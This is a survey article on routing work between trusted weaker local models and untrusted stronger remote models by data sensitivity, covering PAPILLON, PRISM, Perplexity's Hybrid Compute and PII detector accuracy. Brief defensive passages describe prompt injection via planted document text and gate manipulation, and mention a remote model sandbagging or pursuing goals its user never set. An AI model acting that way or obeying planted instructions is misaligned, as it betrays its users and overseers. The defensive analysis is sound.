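# Routing tasks between weaker trusted AI models and stronger untrusted ones by data sensitivity

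## What data-sensitive routing is and who is distrusted

Data-sensitive routing is a way of combining two AI language models when only one of them may see confidential material. The trusted model, which may see everything, is usually small and runs on the user's own device or servers. The untrusted model is more capable and usually belongs to an outside provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Software called a gate judges how sensitive a request is and decides what may pass from the local side, which the user controls, to the remote side.

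A lawyer is drafting a brief in a contract dispute, and the file contains the client's name, notes of a privileged interview and the lowest settlement the client would accept. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) would argue the case better than the model on the office server. If the local model writes the brief alone, nothing leaks, but the brief is only as good as the weaker model can make it. Pasting the whole file into the frontier model gets the best draft but discloses everything. A compromise is for the local model to alter the request before sending it. It might delete the names, replace figures with placeholders (typed tokens such as BALANCE that stand for values kept locally), or rewrite the text to ask about "a supplier" and "a late delivery". The two models can also divide the task, with the remote model setting out the law on late delivery and the structure of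 the argument, and the local model fitting in the client's facts. A more technical kind of division, split inference, runs the first layers of one model locally and sends on the intermediate numbers instead of text.

The legal significance of this choice is unsettled. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that the government could read a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in which he had worked out defence strategies without his lawyers asking him to. Rakoff based part of his reasoning on Anthropic's privacy policy, under which the company collected users' inputs, trained on them and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. In a footnote, he added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege, just as if he had told any other outsider.

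Heppner was a client acting alone, so the lawyer with the contract brief is not quite in his position. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists a lawyer's own use of AI and the use of non-public tools among the questions the ruling left open. It also contrasts the ruling with a Michigan decision about a self-represented party who used ChatGPT. A critic in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, made the seemingly strong objection that law firms already store privileged documents with cloud vendors without losing the privilege, as long as the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. Even so, few lawyers would want to risk their own client's privilege while these questions are open.

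Files kept on a user's own disk can still be exposed to an untrusted model. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports on Airbnb v. Tillman, a trademark case in which a court order required written safeguards before either side submitted confidential documents to an AI tool. The defendant gave Codex, an OpenAI agent program, access to a folder on his hard drive and argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December 2026 the magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access amounted to submitting the documents. The boundary in data-sensitive routing therefore has to depend on which model reads a document, not where the document is stored.

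### The delegation task

Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, turned the lawyer's problem into a formal task they named privacy-conscious delegation. A system has a trusted but weaker language model, M_LOCAL, and an untrusted but stronger one, M_REMOTE. Given a user's query that contains private information, the system must use one or both models to produce the best possible response while revealing as little of that information as possible to M_REMOTE. They suggest measuring the response's quality against the answer M_REMOTE would give to the unaltered query.

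A system can easily reveal nothing by never calling M_REMOTE, or match the yardstick exactly by forwarding q unchanged. In the more interesting cases between these extremes, the local model writes a substitute query q′, sends it to M_REMOTE, and uses the reply to write a final answer. Li and colleagues measure privacy by the leak rate, which is the number of listed items that q′ still contains divided by n. If the lawyer's query holds five private items and the rewritten version still mentions one of them, the leak rate for that query is 20%.

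Deleting the private items can make the remote model's output worse. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a job application based on a résumé. If the employers and universities are deleted, the remote model can't use the information it has about them, and the letter is weaker. Deletion would also weaken the contract brief if the argument depends on the dates or on the wording of a clause.

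The formal task leaves several things open that affect how to read any result built on it. It has two goals but no rule for trading one against the other, so each designer has to decide how much quality to give up to keep one item from leaking. The score weights every item equally, even though the client's surname may already be on the public docket, while leaking the settlement figure could lose the case. Someone must also list the items beforehand, and the list can miss what the request as a whole reveals. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority asking how to share out scarce medical supplies among hospitals. The question suggests an emergency even with every name and number removed.

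Li and colleagues restricted the task to single exchanges, and their system, PAPILLON, addresses a simpler version in which both models work on every query. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) restates the task and notes that the local model could be more selective about when to call the other model. Most people use "routing" to mean this decision about whether to call.

### How it differs from routing by cost

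Most of the large literature on model routing is about saving money. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys systems that choose among several models to get good answers at low cost. In the survey's terms, a router makes one decision per query, before any model has answered. It may judge difficulty from the length of the text or the rarity of its words, or use a trained classifier. RouteLLM, for instance, estimates the probability that a strong, expensive model would beat a weak, cheap one on the query. A cascade sends the query to a small model first and moves it up to a larger model only if the answer looks inadequate.

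None of these signals concerns what the query discloses. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, makes this criticism of RouteLLM and its predecessor FrugalGPT, which in effect treat all prompts as equally confidential. A cost router would keep the lawyer's routine question about filing deadlines on the office server, even though it needs little secrecy, and send out the privileged brief because it is hard. A cascade would also send out the brief, but only after the local draft had failed.

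A request's difficulty and sensitivity are not necessarily related. Easy requests can stay with the trusted local model whatever they contain, and hard requests without secrets can go whole to the stronger, untrusted model. Neither model is satisfactory on its own for requests that are both hard and sensitive. The more elaborate methods, which rewrite or divide requests, are meant for these cases.

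Mistakes are also more serious when routing by sensitivity than by difficulty. If a difficulty router picks the wrong model, the user pays a few cents too much or asks again, but if a sensitivity gate wrongly releases the settlement figure, the disclosure cannot be undone. It is therefore worrying that even difficulty routers, whose errors are minor and fairly easy to measure, perform unevenly. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites a large benchmark on which several sophisticated routers did not consistently beat simple baselines. There is no obvious reason to expect sensitivity to be easier to predict than difficulty.

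The router can also leak data, since it has to read each request to decide where to send it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing*, treat the router itself as a privacy risk and propose running it under secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. Most systems for data-sensitive routing avoid the problem by running the router locally.

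### Three reasons for distrust

"Untrusted" can mean that the user distrusts the provider, outsiders who attack the provider or the model, or the model itself. A defence that works well against one of these can be nearly useless against another.

Even if nobody at the company wishes the user harm, the provider may read what it receives, store it and train on it, and a court may force it to hand the material over. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that describes chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data", which police and opponents in civil suits can seek. In the Kansas case, Robinson recounts, the defendant could promise to erase his own folder but said he could not vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems. The natural defence is to send the provider less. Contracts and retention terms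 also help, though the user can seldom check whether the provider keeps to them.

Outsiders pose two threats. First, they may break into the provider's servers, a risk that Li and colleagues name alongside training on user chats. Sending less data helps here too, because thieves cannot steal what the provider never received. A contract with the provider helps much less, because an honest company can still suffer a breach. Second, attackers may plant text where the model will read it. Langiu cites work in which adversaries took over the behaviour of applications built on language models by injecting malicious instructions. In the contract dispute, a document produced by the other side could contain an instruction telling the model to ask for the client's settlement figure. Removing the client's name from the outgoing request would do little against this, because the attack works through what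 the remote model asks for and sends back. The local side has to check the replies and limit the actions they can trigger.

Finally, the model may act against its user, even when no attacker is involved and the provider means well. It might do poor work on purpose or use its access for goals the user never set. Hiding names and figures gives the model less to misuse, but it does not make the model's answer safe to act on. Research on AI control, which studies how to get useful work from models that may be working against their users, uses "untrusted" for this third kind of distrust, while most privacy research uses it for distrust of the provider.

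A "trusted" model is one that is allowed to see the data, but it may still handle the data badly. For example, a small local model that overlooks a name in a long document will leak it. Wang and colleagues assume that everything on the local device behaves as intended, and they leave compromised devices out of scope. That is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but it means their approach does not protect a law firm with an infected laptop.

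Trust can also depend on whose secret it is. Langiu separates an employee's personal secrets from the institution's, because the employee may want to hide personal secrets from the employer's own monitoring. It also replaces the two-way split with four levels of trust. From lowest to highest, these are free public services, commercial services under contract, models hosted in an approved jurisdiction, and machines the institution runs itself.

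### What the remote side can learn

Most privacy work on delegation assumes an honest-but-curious adversary, which follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it sees. Wang and colleagues assume a cloud provider that gives the guidance it is asked for but may store and jointly analyse everything it receives. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which concerns hospitals that consult remote models, assumes a somewhat stronger adversary. Its remote models also follow their instructions, but they may request further information and pool what they learn. Under that assumption, splitting a patient's details among three providers protects nothing. Neither paper's assumptions cover an attacker who breaks the protocol, so a system that does well against an honest-but-curious provider may still be vulnerable to planted instructions.

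The transcript is everything the untrusted side sees over a whole interaction. Wang and colleagues include both the requests and the replies, and they define privacy over the complete sequence. The lawyer example shows why. One message mentions a dispute over late ferry engines, another asks for precedents from a particular state, and a third gives the month in which the contract ended. Each message might pass a check by itself, but together they could identify one case in a public docket. Follow-up questions are especially risky because the local model tends to ask them when something specific to the case has gone wrong.

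Whether a disclosure is improper is a separate question, usually answered with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. According to her *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, privacy norms govern flows of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition that governs the flow, according to Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*. The client's interview may go from client to lawyer in confidence, but the same words may not go to a newspaper, and a rule based only on the type of information would treat both disclosures the same way.

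Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, apply the five parameters to delegation. The user is the sender, the remote model is the recipient, and the subject and type of information keep their ordinary meaning. The transmission principle becomes task necessity, meaning that a detail should be sent if and only if the remote model needs it for the task. In their example, a peanut allergy should be included in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for a Python script that renames files. A filter that strips personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and account numbers, may leave the allergy in the script request, which Huang and colleagues call over-disclosure, or remove it from the snack request, which they call over-removal.

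However, task necessity is a narrower test than Nissenbaum's theory. The remote model may well need the settlement figure to give good advice on negotiation, but the lawyer's duty of confidence could still forbid sending it. A gate that checks only necessity would let the figure through.

Contextual integrity offers grounds for judging a flow but puts no number on what an observer learns. Local differential privacy does. It requires the device to randomise data before sending it, in such a way that the output says little about the input. Write R for the randomising procedure. R satisfies the definition with parameter ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output y,

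Pr[R(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) = y].

At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the input, so an observer learns nothing and the output is useless. Larger values permit more leakage. The allowed ratio between the two probabilities rises from about 2.7 at ε = 1 to about 22,000 at ε = 10.

Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, describe a classic case, Stanley Warner's method for surveys on embarrassing questions. Each respondent gives the true answer with probability 2/3 and the false one with probability 1/3. A "yes" is then twice as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε = 2 and ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. After one answer, an observer who started at even odds can move only to two to one. The guarantee weakens with repetition. If the same person answers ten times with fresh randomness,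 the factors multiply, and the bound rises from 2 to 1,024. A long consultation should therefore be judged by the total privacy loss over its transcript.

The local version has the advantage that nobody has to trust the recipient. In the more common central version, a trusted curator collects the raw data and adds noise only to the published results, so someone who hacks the server can get the raw data. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, from NIST, the US standards institute, explains that with local noise the hacker finds only noisy data. However, local noise makes the results less accurate. NIST gives the example of Apple's counts of emoji use, which are informative only for the most popular emojis.

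Noise does more harm in delegation than in a survey. If 30% of a population would truthfully say yes, Warner's method produces about 43% yes answers, and a statistician who knows the probabilities can work back to 30% because the errors average out over thousands of people. The lawyer has only one brief, so the errors can't average out. Noise strong enough to hide the client's facts also changes the facts the remote model has to reason from. Some designers therefore randomise only the names and figures in a request, but then the privacy guarantee covers only those words and not the sentences around them.

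## How a gate decides which model sees a request

Most gates begin by searching a request for words that name something private. *PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, describes one such gate and gives a formula for nearly every step, so a reader can work out by hand what the gate would do with a given request. The gate has three routes. It sends harmless requests to the remote model unchanged and keeps very sensitive ones with the local model. Requests in between take a mixed route, on which the local device scrambles names and similar details, the remote model writes an outline from the scrambled text, and the local model turns the outline into an answer.

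### PRISM's score and flag

PRISM first runs a named entity recogniser, a program that finds names, places, organisations and similar items in a text and gives each one a category. Zhan and colleagues suggest Presidio, a Microsoft tool. Each category carries a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer sets in advance, and a person's name weighs more than a nationality. The risk score of a prompt P is the sum of the weights of its m entities:

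R(P) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ.

When a gate scores a request by adding up the weights of its entities, the score grows with the number of entities, so a long harmless request can outscore a short damaging one. For example, if a name weighs 0.9 and a city 0.2, a request that names a lawyer's client scores 0.9, while a question about a rail trip through six cities scores 1.2.

PRISM also looks for a first-person pronoun or a person's name anywhere in the prompt. If it finds either, it marks every entity in the prompt for protection; otherwise it marks none. In Zhan and colleagues' example, PRISM marks Tokyo in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" but not in a question about which country Tokyo is in.

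The flag works less well for the impersonal notes that professionals write, because it depends on names and pronouns. One of PRISM's sample prompts describes a 28-year-old female patient named Emma who has a headache and dizziness. Her name sets off the flag, but doctors often leave names out, and without hers nothing in the note would be marked. The lawyer might write, "Draft a counter-offer. Lowest acceptable settlement $400,000, opening demand $900,000." This note has no name or pronoun, so the flag stays off, even though the note contains the most damaging fact in the file. The flag also marks harmless questions such as "When did Napoleon invade Russia?" because they contain a name.

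The risk score could still protect the lawyer's note if the recogniser counts sums of money as entities and the gate keeps high-scoring requests local. If the gate picks the mixed route instead, the settlement figure would be sent out unchanged, because the scrambling step relies on marks and the note has none.

The gate feeds the score and the marks into a simple learned function that produces one number for each of the three routes. A softmax converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the gate picks the route with the largest share. Because the marks are either all on or all off, the decision depends on little more than the total score and the number of entities. The gate also treats all mistakes as equally bad. For example, with shares of 0.40 for remote, 0.35 for mixed and 0.25 for local, it sends the full prompt to the remote model, although the two protected routes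 have a combined share of 0.60.

Zhan and colleagues are not entirely clear about what the gate is trained on. In the main text, they define the training target as the quality of the generated text, but in the appendix they use prompts labelled with the correct route. The difference matters because training a gate only for good answers would favor sending every request to the stronger model.

### The noisy route

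On the mixed route, the device applies randomised response to each marked entity, which is Warner's survey method extended from two possible answers to many. With K options, it keeps the true one with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. PRISM does this twice. It first randomises the entity's category, so that a place may become a person, and then picks a value from the list for whatever category came out. The total ε is split between the two layers according to the entity's weight w:

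ε₁ = ε · w / (w + (1 − w)α) for the category, and ε₂ = ε − ε₁ for the value.

Here α is a tuning constant between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the category's share is ε times w. The table gives this share for a total ε of 2, with ten categories and ten values in each.

| Weight of the entity | ε₁ | True category kept | ε₂ | True value kept, if the category survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (such as a name) | 1.8 | 40% | 0.2 | 12% |
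| 0.2 (such as a nationality) | 0.4 | 14% | 1.6 | 35% |

Zhan and colleagues say that giving a sensitive category more of the budget protects it more, but it protects it less, because a larger budget (ε) means less noise. The category of a name stays the same 40% of the time, compared with 14% for a nationality, and a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The value layer, by contrast, hides names better than nationalities.

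The mistake doesn't break the overall guarantee, because the two parts still add up to 2. In this example, the original word gets through about 5% of the time at either weight. The mistake does make the text less useful. The formula happens to handle names fairly well, because swapping one name for another leaves a sensible sentence. But it usually replaces a low-weight entity with something from a different category, although Zhan and colleagues intended the category to stay the same. In one of their sample prompts, a traveller plans to go "solo to Emma".

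The reported results may not test this formula, because the appendix gives fixed values of ε₁ = 0.3 and ε₂ = 0.7 for the main experiments. With ten categories, an entity would then keep its true category only 13% of the time, whatever its weight.

The remote model receives the scrambled prompt as ordinary text, along with a few worked examples, and writes a sketch of at most 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). The local model then combines the sketch with the original prompt, which never left the device. In the Tokyo example, the sketch proposes a day of arrival and exploration followed by a day of culture and local food. The local model has to add everything specific to Tokyo, such as Shibuya, the Meiji Shrine and the ramen shops, and this is where a stronger model would have helped most.

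The formal privacy guarantee covers an entity only if the recogniser found it, the flag marked it and the prompt took the mixed route. A word that the recogniser misses goes out unchanged. If two prompts differ only in that word, the remote side can always tell them apart, so no finite ε describes the protection. A prompt on the remote route gets no noise. The choice of route also depends on the entities, so changing one name could move a prompt from the mixed route to the remote one. The ε of the noise step therefore can't serve as the ε of the whole system.

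The guarantee also applies to only one entity at a time. Zhan and colleagues show that the bound for changing all n entities in a prompt is n times as large, so ten entities at ε = 1 have a joint bound of ε = 10, which is very weak.

The noise also doesn't solve the problem that Zhan and colleagues use to motivate it. In their example, a man called Bob has had his name masked in one record, but a reader can link that record to a second one because both mention his black dog. PRISM would scramble Bob's name but leave "black dog" unchanged, because it is not a named entity.

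### What the PRISM experiments measured

Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 prompts, 40 each on tourism, medicine, banking and general knowledge. The local models ran on a laptop graphics card, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. PRISM averaged 6.88, compared with 8.14 for sending everything to the remote model and 5.09 for keeping everything local. Two simpler methods were also tested. Adding noise to every token scored 5.72, and adding it only to recognised entities scored 5.94.

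PRISM took 7.92 seconds per prompt and used 687 joules on the local device. Remote-only took 5.13 seconds and used 296 joules, and local-only took 17.84 seconds and used 1,574 joules. PRISM took less than half as long as running the local model alone, which is attractive because privacy tools usually make a system slower.

However, they measured only quality, time and energy. They did not count how many names, diagnoses or account numbers reached the remote model, though later re-tests by others supplied such figures. The quality score is also hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts took each route. Sending a random 59% of prompts to the remote model in full, and keeping the rest local, would also be expected to score 6.88. A quarter of the test prompts were general-knowledge questions that contained nothing sensitive, so a gate can send them to the remote model without reducing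 privacy.

### Perplexity's Hybrid Compute

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a commercial gate for Mac users on 1 September 2026. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that in Perplexity's Hybrid Compute feature, a frontier model in the cloud breaks a task into steps and assigns them. Web research and difficult reasoning stay in the cloud, while a smaller model on the Mac handles steps that involve private files. In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, a lawyer updates a draft brief from privileged case files on a Mac while a cloud agent collects public case law. Perplexity says only anonymised legal questions left the machine.

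The Privacy Gate, a classifier that runs on the Mac, checks prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs before they go to the cloud, according to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026). When it flags something, the user decides whether that part of the task runs locally or goes to the cloud anyway. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* lists masking the details and refusing the action as further options, with the strictest treatment for passwords, payment cards and government IDs. To mask details, the Mac replaces names, addresses and account numbers with stand-ins and restores the originals when the answer returns, according to Perplexity's website, as quoted by Hall in *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*. Companies can set one sensitivity policy for all their staff and keep a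 record of what leaves each machine.

PRISM's gate reads a request before any remote model is involved. Hybrid Compute instead starts in the cloud, where a model called the orchestrator plans the task. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac engineering, told reporters that the orchestrator breaks down the task "based on the prompt", so the prompt, or a masked copy of it, must leave the Mac before any step can come back. The prompt "update the brief using the client interview and stay above our settlement floor" reveals that there is a dispute, that the client gave an interview and that the client would settle. Masking would remove none of this, because the prompt contains no names or account numbers.

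The orchestrator may also need the local model's findings. If the next piece of research depends on whether the client knew about the delay, the local model has to return a yes or a no, and a classifier that looks for names will let either through, even if the answer is sensitive. It is also unclear how the check works for tasks that start on an iPhone. The classifier runs on the Mac, so a prompt typed on the phone would have to go there before it went to the cloud.

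Perplexity sells another product, for a small NVIDIA computer, that works in the opposite order. MacTech reports that the product starts tasks on the user's hardware and uses cloud models only with permission. This order seems safer for a lawyer, but it means a weaker model has to do the planning.

Perplexity has published the classifier, so there are figures for its accuracy. The model card for *pplx-pii-masking* describes a model of about 600 million parameters that labels nine kinds of private text and scores the sensitivity of the whole conversation. Most of the nine are identifiers such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. A settlement figure does not clearly fit any of the nine, so the lawyer would have to rely on the overall score being high enough.

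On Perplexity's own benchmark of 13,479 documents, the Mac version of the classifier, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, caught 74.8% of the sensitive characters (recall), according to its model card. Of the characters it flagged, 41% were sensitive (precision). These figures are for a June 2026 version, and the finished product may use a newer one or apply extra rules.

Asking the user helps with false alarms but not with missed items, because the gate only asks about items it flags. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* reports that users can review the list of files to be kept local before work begins, which partly addresses this problem. A careful lawyer would notice an interview file missing from the list, but probably not a name the gate had missed on page 40 of a file it cleared.

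Length may be another problem. The classifier reads at most 4,096 tokens at a time, or about 3,000 words, so the software has to cut longer texts into pieces. If it dropped the excess instead, it could lose the most important part. *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of chats that users had shared publicly, found that 60% of the private disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter.

### How accurate the detectors are

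Perplexity's classifier is one of several recent PII detectors small enough to run locally. Another is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, which labels eight kinds of private text. Tonic.ai, which sells competing tools, tested it on more realistic material in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026). Pioneer's *GLiNER2-PII* presents a rival detector and compares it with Privacy Filter on SPY, a benchmark of legal and medical text. The table below reports F1, a standard score that combines precision and recall.

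| Detector | Test material | Recall | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | PII-Masking-300k (synthetic) | 98% | 96% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | SPY, legal / medical | 64% / 67% | 37% on average | Pioneer |
| Privacy Filter | Health-record notes | 38% | – | *Benchmarking OpenAI’s Privacy Filter* |
| Privacy Filter | Text from the open web | 10% | – | *Benchmarking OpenAI’s Privacy Filter* |
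| GLiNER2-PII | SPY, legal / medical | 72% / 68% | 47% on average | Pioneer |
| Perplexity's Mac classifier | AI4Privacy (synthetic) | – | 95% | Perplexity |
| Perplexity's Mac classifier | Perplexity's own benchmark | 75% | 53% | Perplexity |

The two highest scores come from AI4Privacy, a family of synthetic datasets that includes PII-Masking-300k. Its labels may be unreliable. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel part of it using detailed written definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples lost their label. One was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which had been labeled as containing a passport number although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. A detector trained on similar data can score well by flagging any odd string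 of characters, which would be less useful on a real case file.

The new labels are also open to dispute. When Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge a sample of the disagreements, they agreed with the new labels only about 70% of the time. In a second dataset the error was the opposite, with the original labels omitting IP addresses inside web links. A recall of 98% therefore means finding 98% of the items the labellers chose to count.

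The low scores should be read with caution too, because Tonic.ai and Pioneer both gain if Privacy Filter looks bad. SPY counts an identifier only if it belongs to the author of the text, so a detector that flags everyone's details loses precision and F1. This doesn't lower recall, which matters more for a gate. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter can miss unusual identifiers and recommends human review for legal, medical and financial work. It also reports that a small amount of further training on one specialised task raised F1 from 54% to 96%, so a law firm willing to label some of its own documents could probably do much better than the table suggests.

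*REDACT* (2026), a benchmark of 51 types of personal information in 25 languages, found that a detector with a high overall F1 can still fail severely on particular types. A detector may recognise "John Smith" but not "J.S.". On *PIIBench* (2026), which merges ten datasets with 48 types, all eight published systems had an F1 below 14%. Much of the shortfall comes from mismatched categories, since a detector built for financial text can't label types it wasn't trained on.

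Such gaps also affect PRISM if it uses Presidio. *CAMP* (2026), a system that tracks what a user has disclosed over a conversation, needed custom Presidio patterns for salaries, street addresses and fragments of account numbers. Changing the type of detector does not obviously solve the problem. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared fixed rules, a simple statistical classifier, a GLiNER model and a language model acting as judge, and none was best throughout.

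### From missed items to a sending rule

A request often contains several sensitive items, so a detector with 95% recall can still miss something in many requests. If a request contains ten items and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of catching them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of such requests leak at least one item. That share falls to about 18% at 98% recall and rises to 96% at 72% recall, the best result on legal text in the table. To leak something from only one in a hundred of these requests, the detector would need a recall of about 99.9% per item.

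Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again on the next page. In the extreme case, where it catches either all ten items in a request or none, only 5% of requests would leak, but those would leak everything. The leak rate per item is 5% whether or not the errors are independent. Whether many small leaks are worse than a few complete ones depends on the secret. Langiu avoids the question by counting any sensitive item in an outgoing request as a critical breach, however minor.

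A gate also needs a limit on how much risk to accept. Let g be the gain from the remote model's better answer, L the loss if the request is sensitive, and p the probability that it is. Sending is worthwhile on average if pL is less than g, so the gate should send the request only when p is below g/L. If the loss from a leak is 200 times the gain from the better answer, the limit is 1/200, or 0.5%.

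Even after a request passes a good detector, its chance of being sensitive may be above that limit. Suppose 20% of a firm's requests are sensitive, and a detector stops 95% of those while letting through 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it lets through 10 sensitive and 720 harmless ones. About 1.4% of the requests that pass are therefore sensitive, nearly three times the limit. By this rule, the firm should send none of them to the untrusted model unless it has some other way of telling them apart. A pass would be enough only if the detector missed fewer than about 1.8% of sensitive requests.

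PRISM doesn't set such a limit because it takes whichever route has the largest share. Someone could add one, but the shares would have to be accurate probabilities, which is hard to check for rare events. By a common rule of thumb, if a test of n cases shows no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. Showing that the leak rate is below 0.5% would therefore take about 600 requests with no leaks, but PRISM's test set had 160.

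The ratio of 200 is only an illustration, and the right ratio varies even within one office. It might be close to zero for a question about filing deadlines and in the thousands for one about the settlement figure. This is an argument against using a single sensitivity policy for a whole company, even though a single policy is easier to audit.

### Manipulating the gate and reading its choices

The errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker could also cause errors deliberately by planting text in the other side's documents or on a web page. The text might make private material look harmless, so that the gate releases it. Text that looks highly sensitive could instead push the task onto the weaker local model, which may do the job badly or be easier to mislead.

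How easily a gate can be fooled depends partly on how it works. A language model used as a gate can weigh context that simpler detectors miss, but it may also follow instructions in the text it is judging. A classifier that only labels words can't follow instructions, though unusual wording or spelling may still get past it. Langiu's gate is a local language model that monitors the whole conversation, partly because fixed patterns are easy to evade, but this choice increases the risk that the gate will follow instructions in the text.

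A sensible precaution is to let a document's content tighten the restrictions but never loosen them. If the firm has marked a folder as privileged, no text in its files should cause the gate to send them to the untrusted model. The gate can also combine a language model with fixed rules and apply the stricter result. Both measures will keep more harmless requests local, and neither protects a sensitive document that nobody marked and no detector recognised.

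A gate's routing choices can reveal something even if it never releases any private text. If a firm usually sends the provider forty questions a day about one contract dispute and suddenly sends none, the provider might guess that settlement talks have begun. In Hybrid Compute, the orchestrator assigns the local steps itself, so it has direct information about which parts of the task involved private files.

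A choice among three routes can leak at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per request, though this adds up over a long transcript. Zhan and colleagues argue that a training term based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the gate spreads its shares across the routes, reduces the leakage by keeping the gate from becoming too certain. But the term as they write it penalises evenly spread shares, so a large penalty should make the gate more certain, the reverse of what their theorem states. In any case, the finished system always takes the route with the largest share, so the same prompt always gets the same route and the gate's uncertainty doesn't hide any information.

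Choosing the route at random would hide more from the provider, but Zhan and colleagues decided against it because it would sometimes send a sensitive prompt in full to the remote model. A firm could instead keep all work on a matter local from the day the matter opens, so that the provider sees no change when the talks begin, but the firm would then lose the remote model's help on routine questions too.

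## Rewriting a request before the remote model sees it

When a request is too sensitive to send in full, the local model can send a less revealing version and still get some help from the remote model. In the contract dispute, that version is the question about "a supplier" and "a late delivery".

### How PAPILLON works

PAPILLON, Li and colleagues' system for privacy-conscious delegation, is the usual baseline for this approach. A local model, instructed to act as a "prompt creator", turns the user's query q into a substitute q′. The remote model answers q′ without seeing q. The same local model, now instructed to act as an "information aggregator", reads both q and the remote answer and writes the final response.

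In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user wants a cold-call script that mentions his name, Demone Johnson, and his company, J's Courier Services. The prompt creator writes a request for a script in which a caller introduces a company and its services. The remote model returns a script with blanks, and the local model fills in the name and adapts the sales pitch to deliveries. No private item leaves the device, and the result was judged at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer to the user. The method suits this task because a sales script has much the same structure whoever is calling.

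Li and colleagues did not retrain the local model. They searched for better instructions with an optimiser called MIPRO v2, in which a language model proposes new wordings, tests them on small batches of queries and keeps the best. Each search ran for 200 trials and used 150 queries for training and 150 for validation. The optimiser tried to maximise

(Quality − Leak + Form) / 2.

Quality is 1 if the final answer is at least as good as a target answer and 0 otherwise. Leak is the query's leak rate. Form is 1 if q′ is a proper prompt, with no preamble, and 0 otherwise.

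This score provides a rule for trading quality against privacy, which the formal task lacks. It gives a good answer the same weight as keeping every listed item in the query secret. A lawyer's score would therefore not fall if disclosing the whole list turned a failed brief into a good one, a trade few clients would accept.

### The PUPA benchmark and its scoring

To test PAPILLON, Li and colleagues built PUPA, a benchmark of 901 real user turns. They took the turns from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. They chose turns involving job and visa applications, financial and corporate matters, and quoted emails, because people tend to include names and companies word for word in these. They tested on 237 of the turns and drew the optimiser's queries from the other 664. A query contains about three private items on average.

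In symbols, the leak rate is

Leak(q′) = (1/n) · Σⱼ [pⱼ appears in q′],

where the bracket is 1 if a language model finds the listed item pⱼ in q′ and 0 if not. To make the list, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini redact each query and counted whatever it removed. They told it to remove names, companies, places, addresses and social media links.

The leak rate formula doesn't count secrets that are missing from the list. One PUPA query is a message telling someone called Frank that Vincent van Lith has agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00. The list for this query contains both names and the city of Amsterdam, but not the negotiated price. A similar list would probably omit the lawyer's settlement figure too, so a rewrite could disclose the figure and still have a leak rate of zero.

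To assess quality, Li and colleagues use a language model as a judge to compare PAPILLON's answer with the target answer, which the user originally got from ChatGPT. They ask the judge "Is response A at least as good as response B?" twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because such judges tend to favour an answer for its position.

| PAPILLON's answer as A | Target as A | Meaning | Score |
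|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | PAPILLON is better | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Tie | 1 |
| No | No | Contradiction, treated as a tie | 1 |
| No | Yes | The target is better | 0 |

Swapping the order removes much of the position bias, but counting every inconsistency in PAPILLON's favor makes the test lenient. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would give an average quality of 75%.

### Early results on 2024 models

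With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, PAPILLON kept quality on 85.5% of queries and leaked 7.5% of the private items. GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2% when it received the original queries and 77.2% when it received them with the private items blanked out. Rewriting therefore recovered most of the quality lost by blanking items out, although Llama alone scored 81.5%.

If each query has three items, a leak rate of 7.5% could mean that 7.5% of queries leaked all three or that about 22% leaked one.

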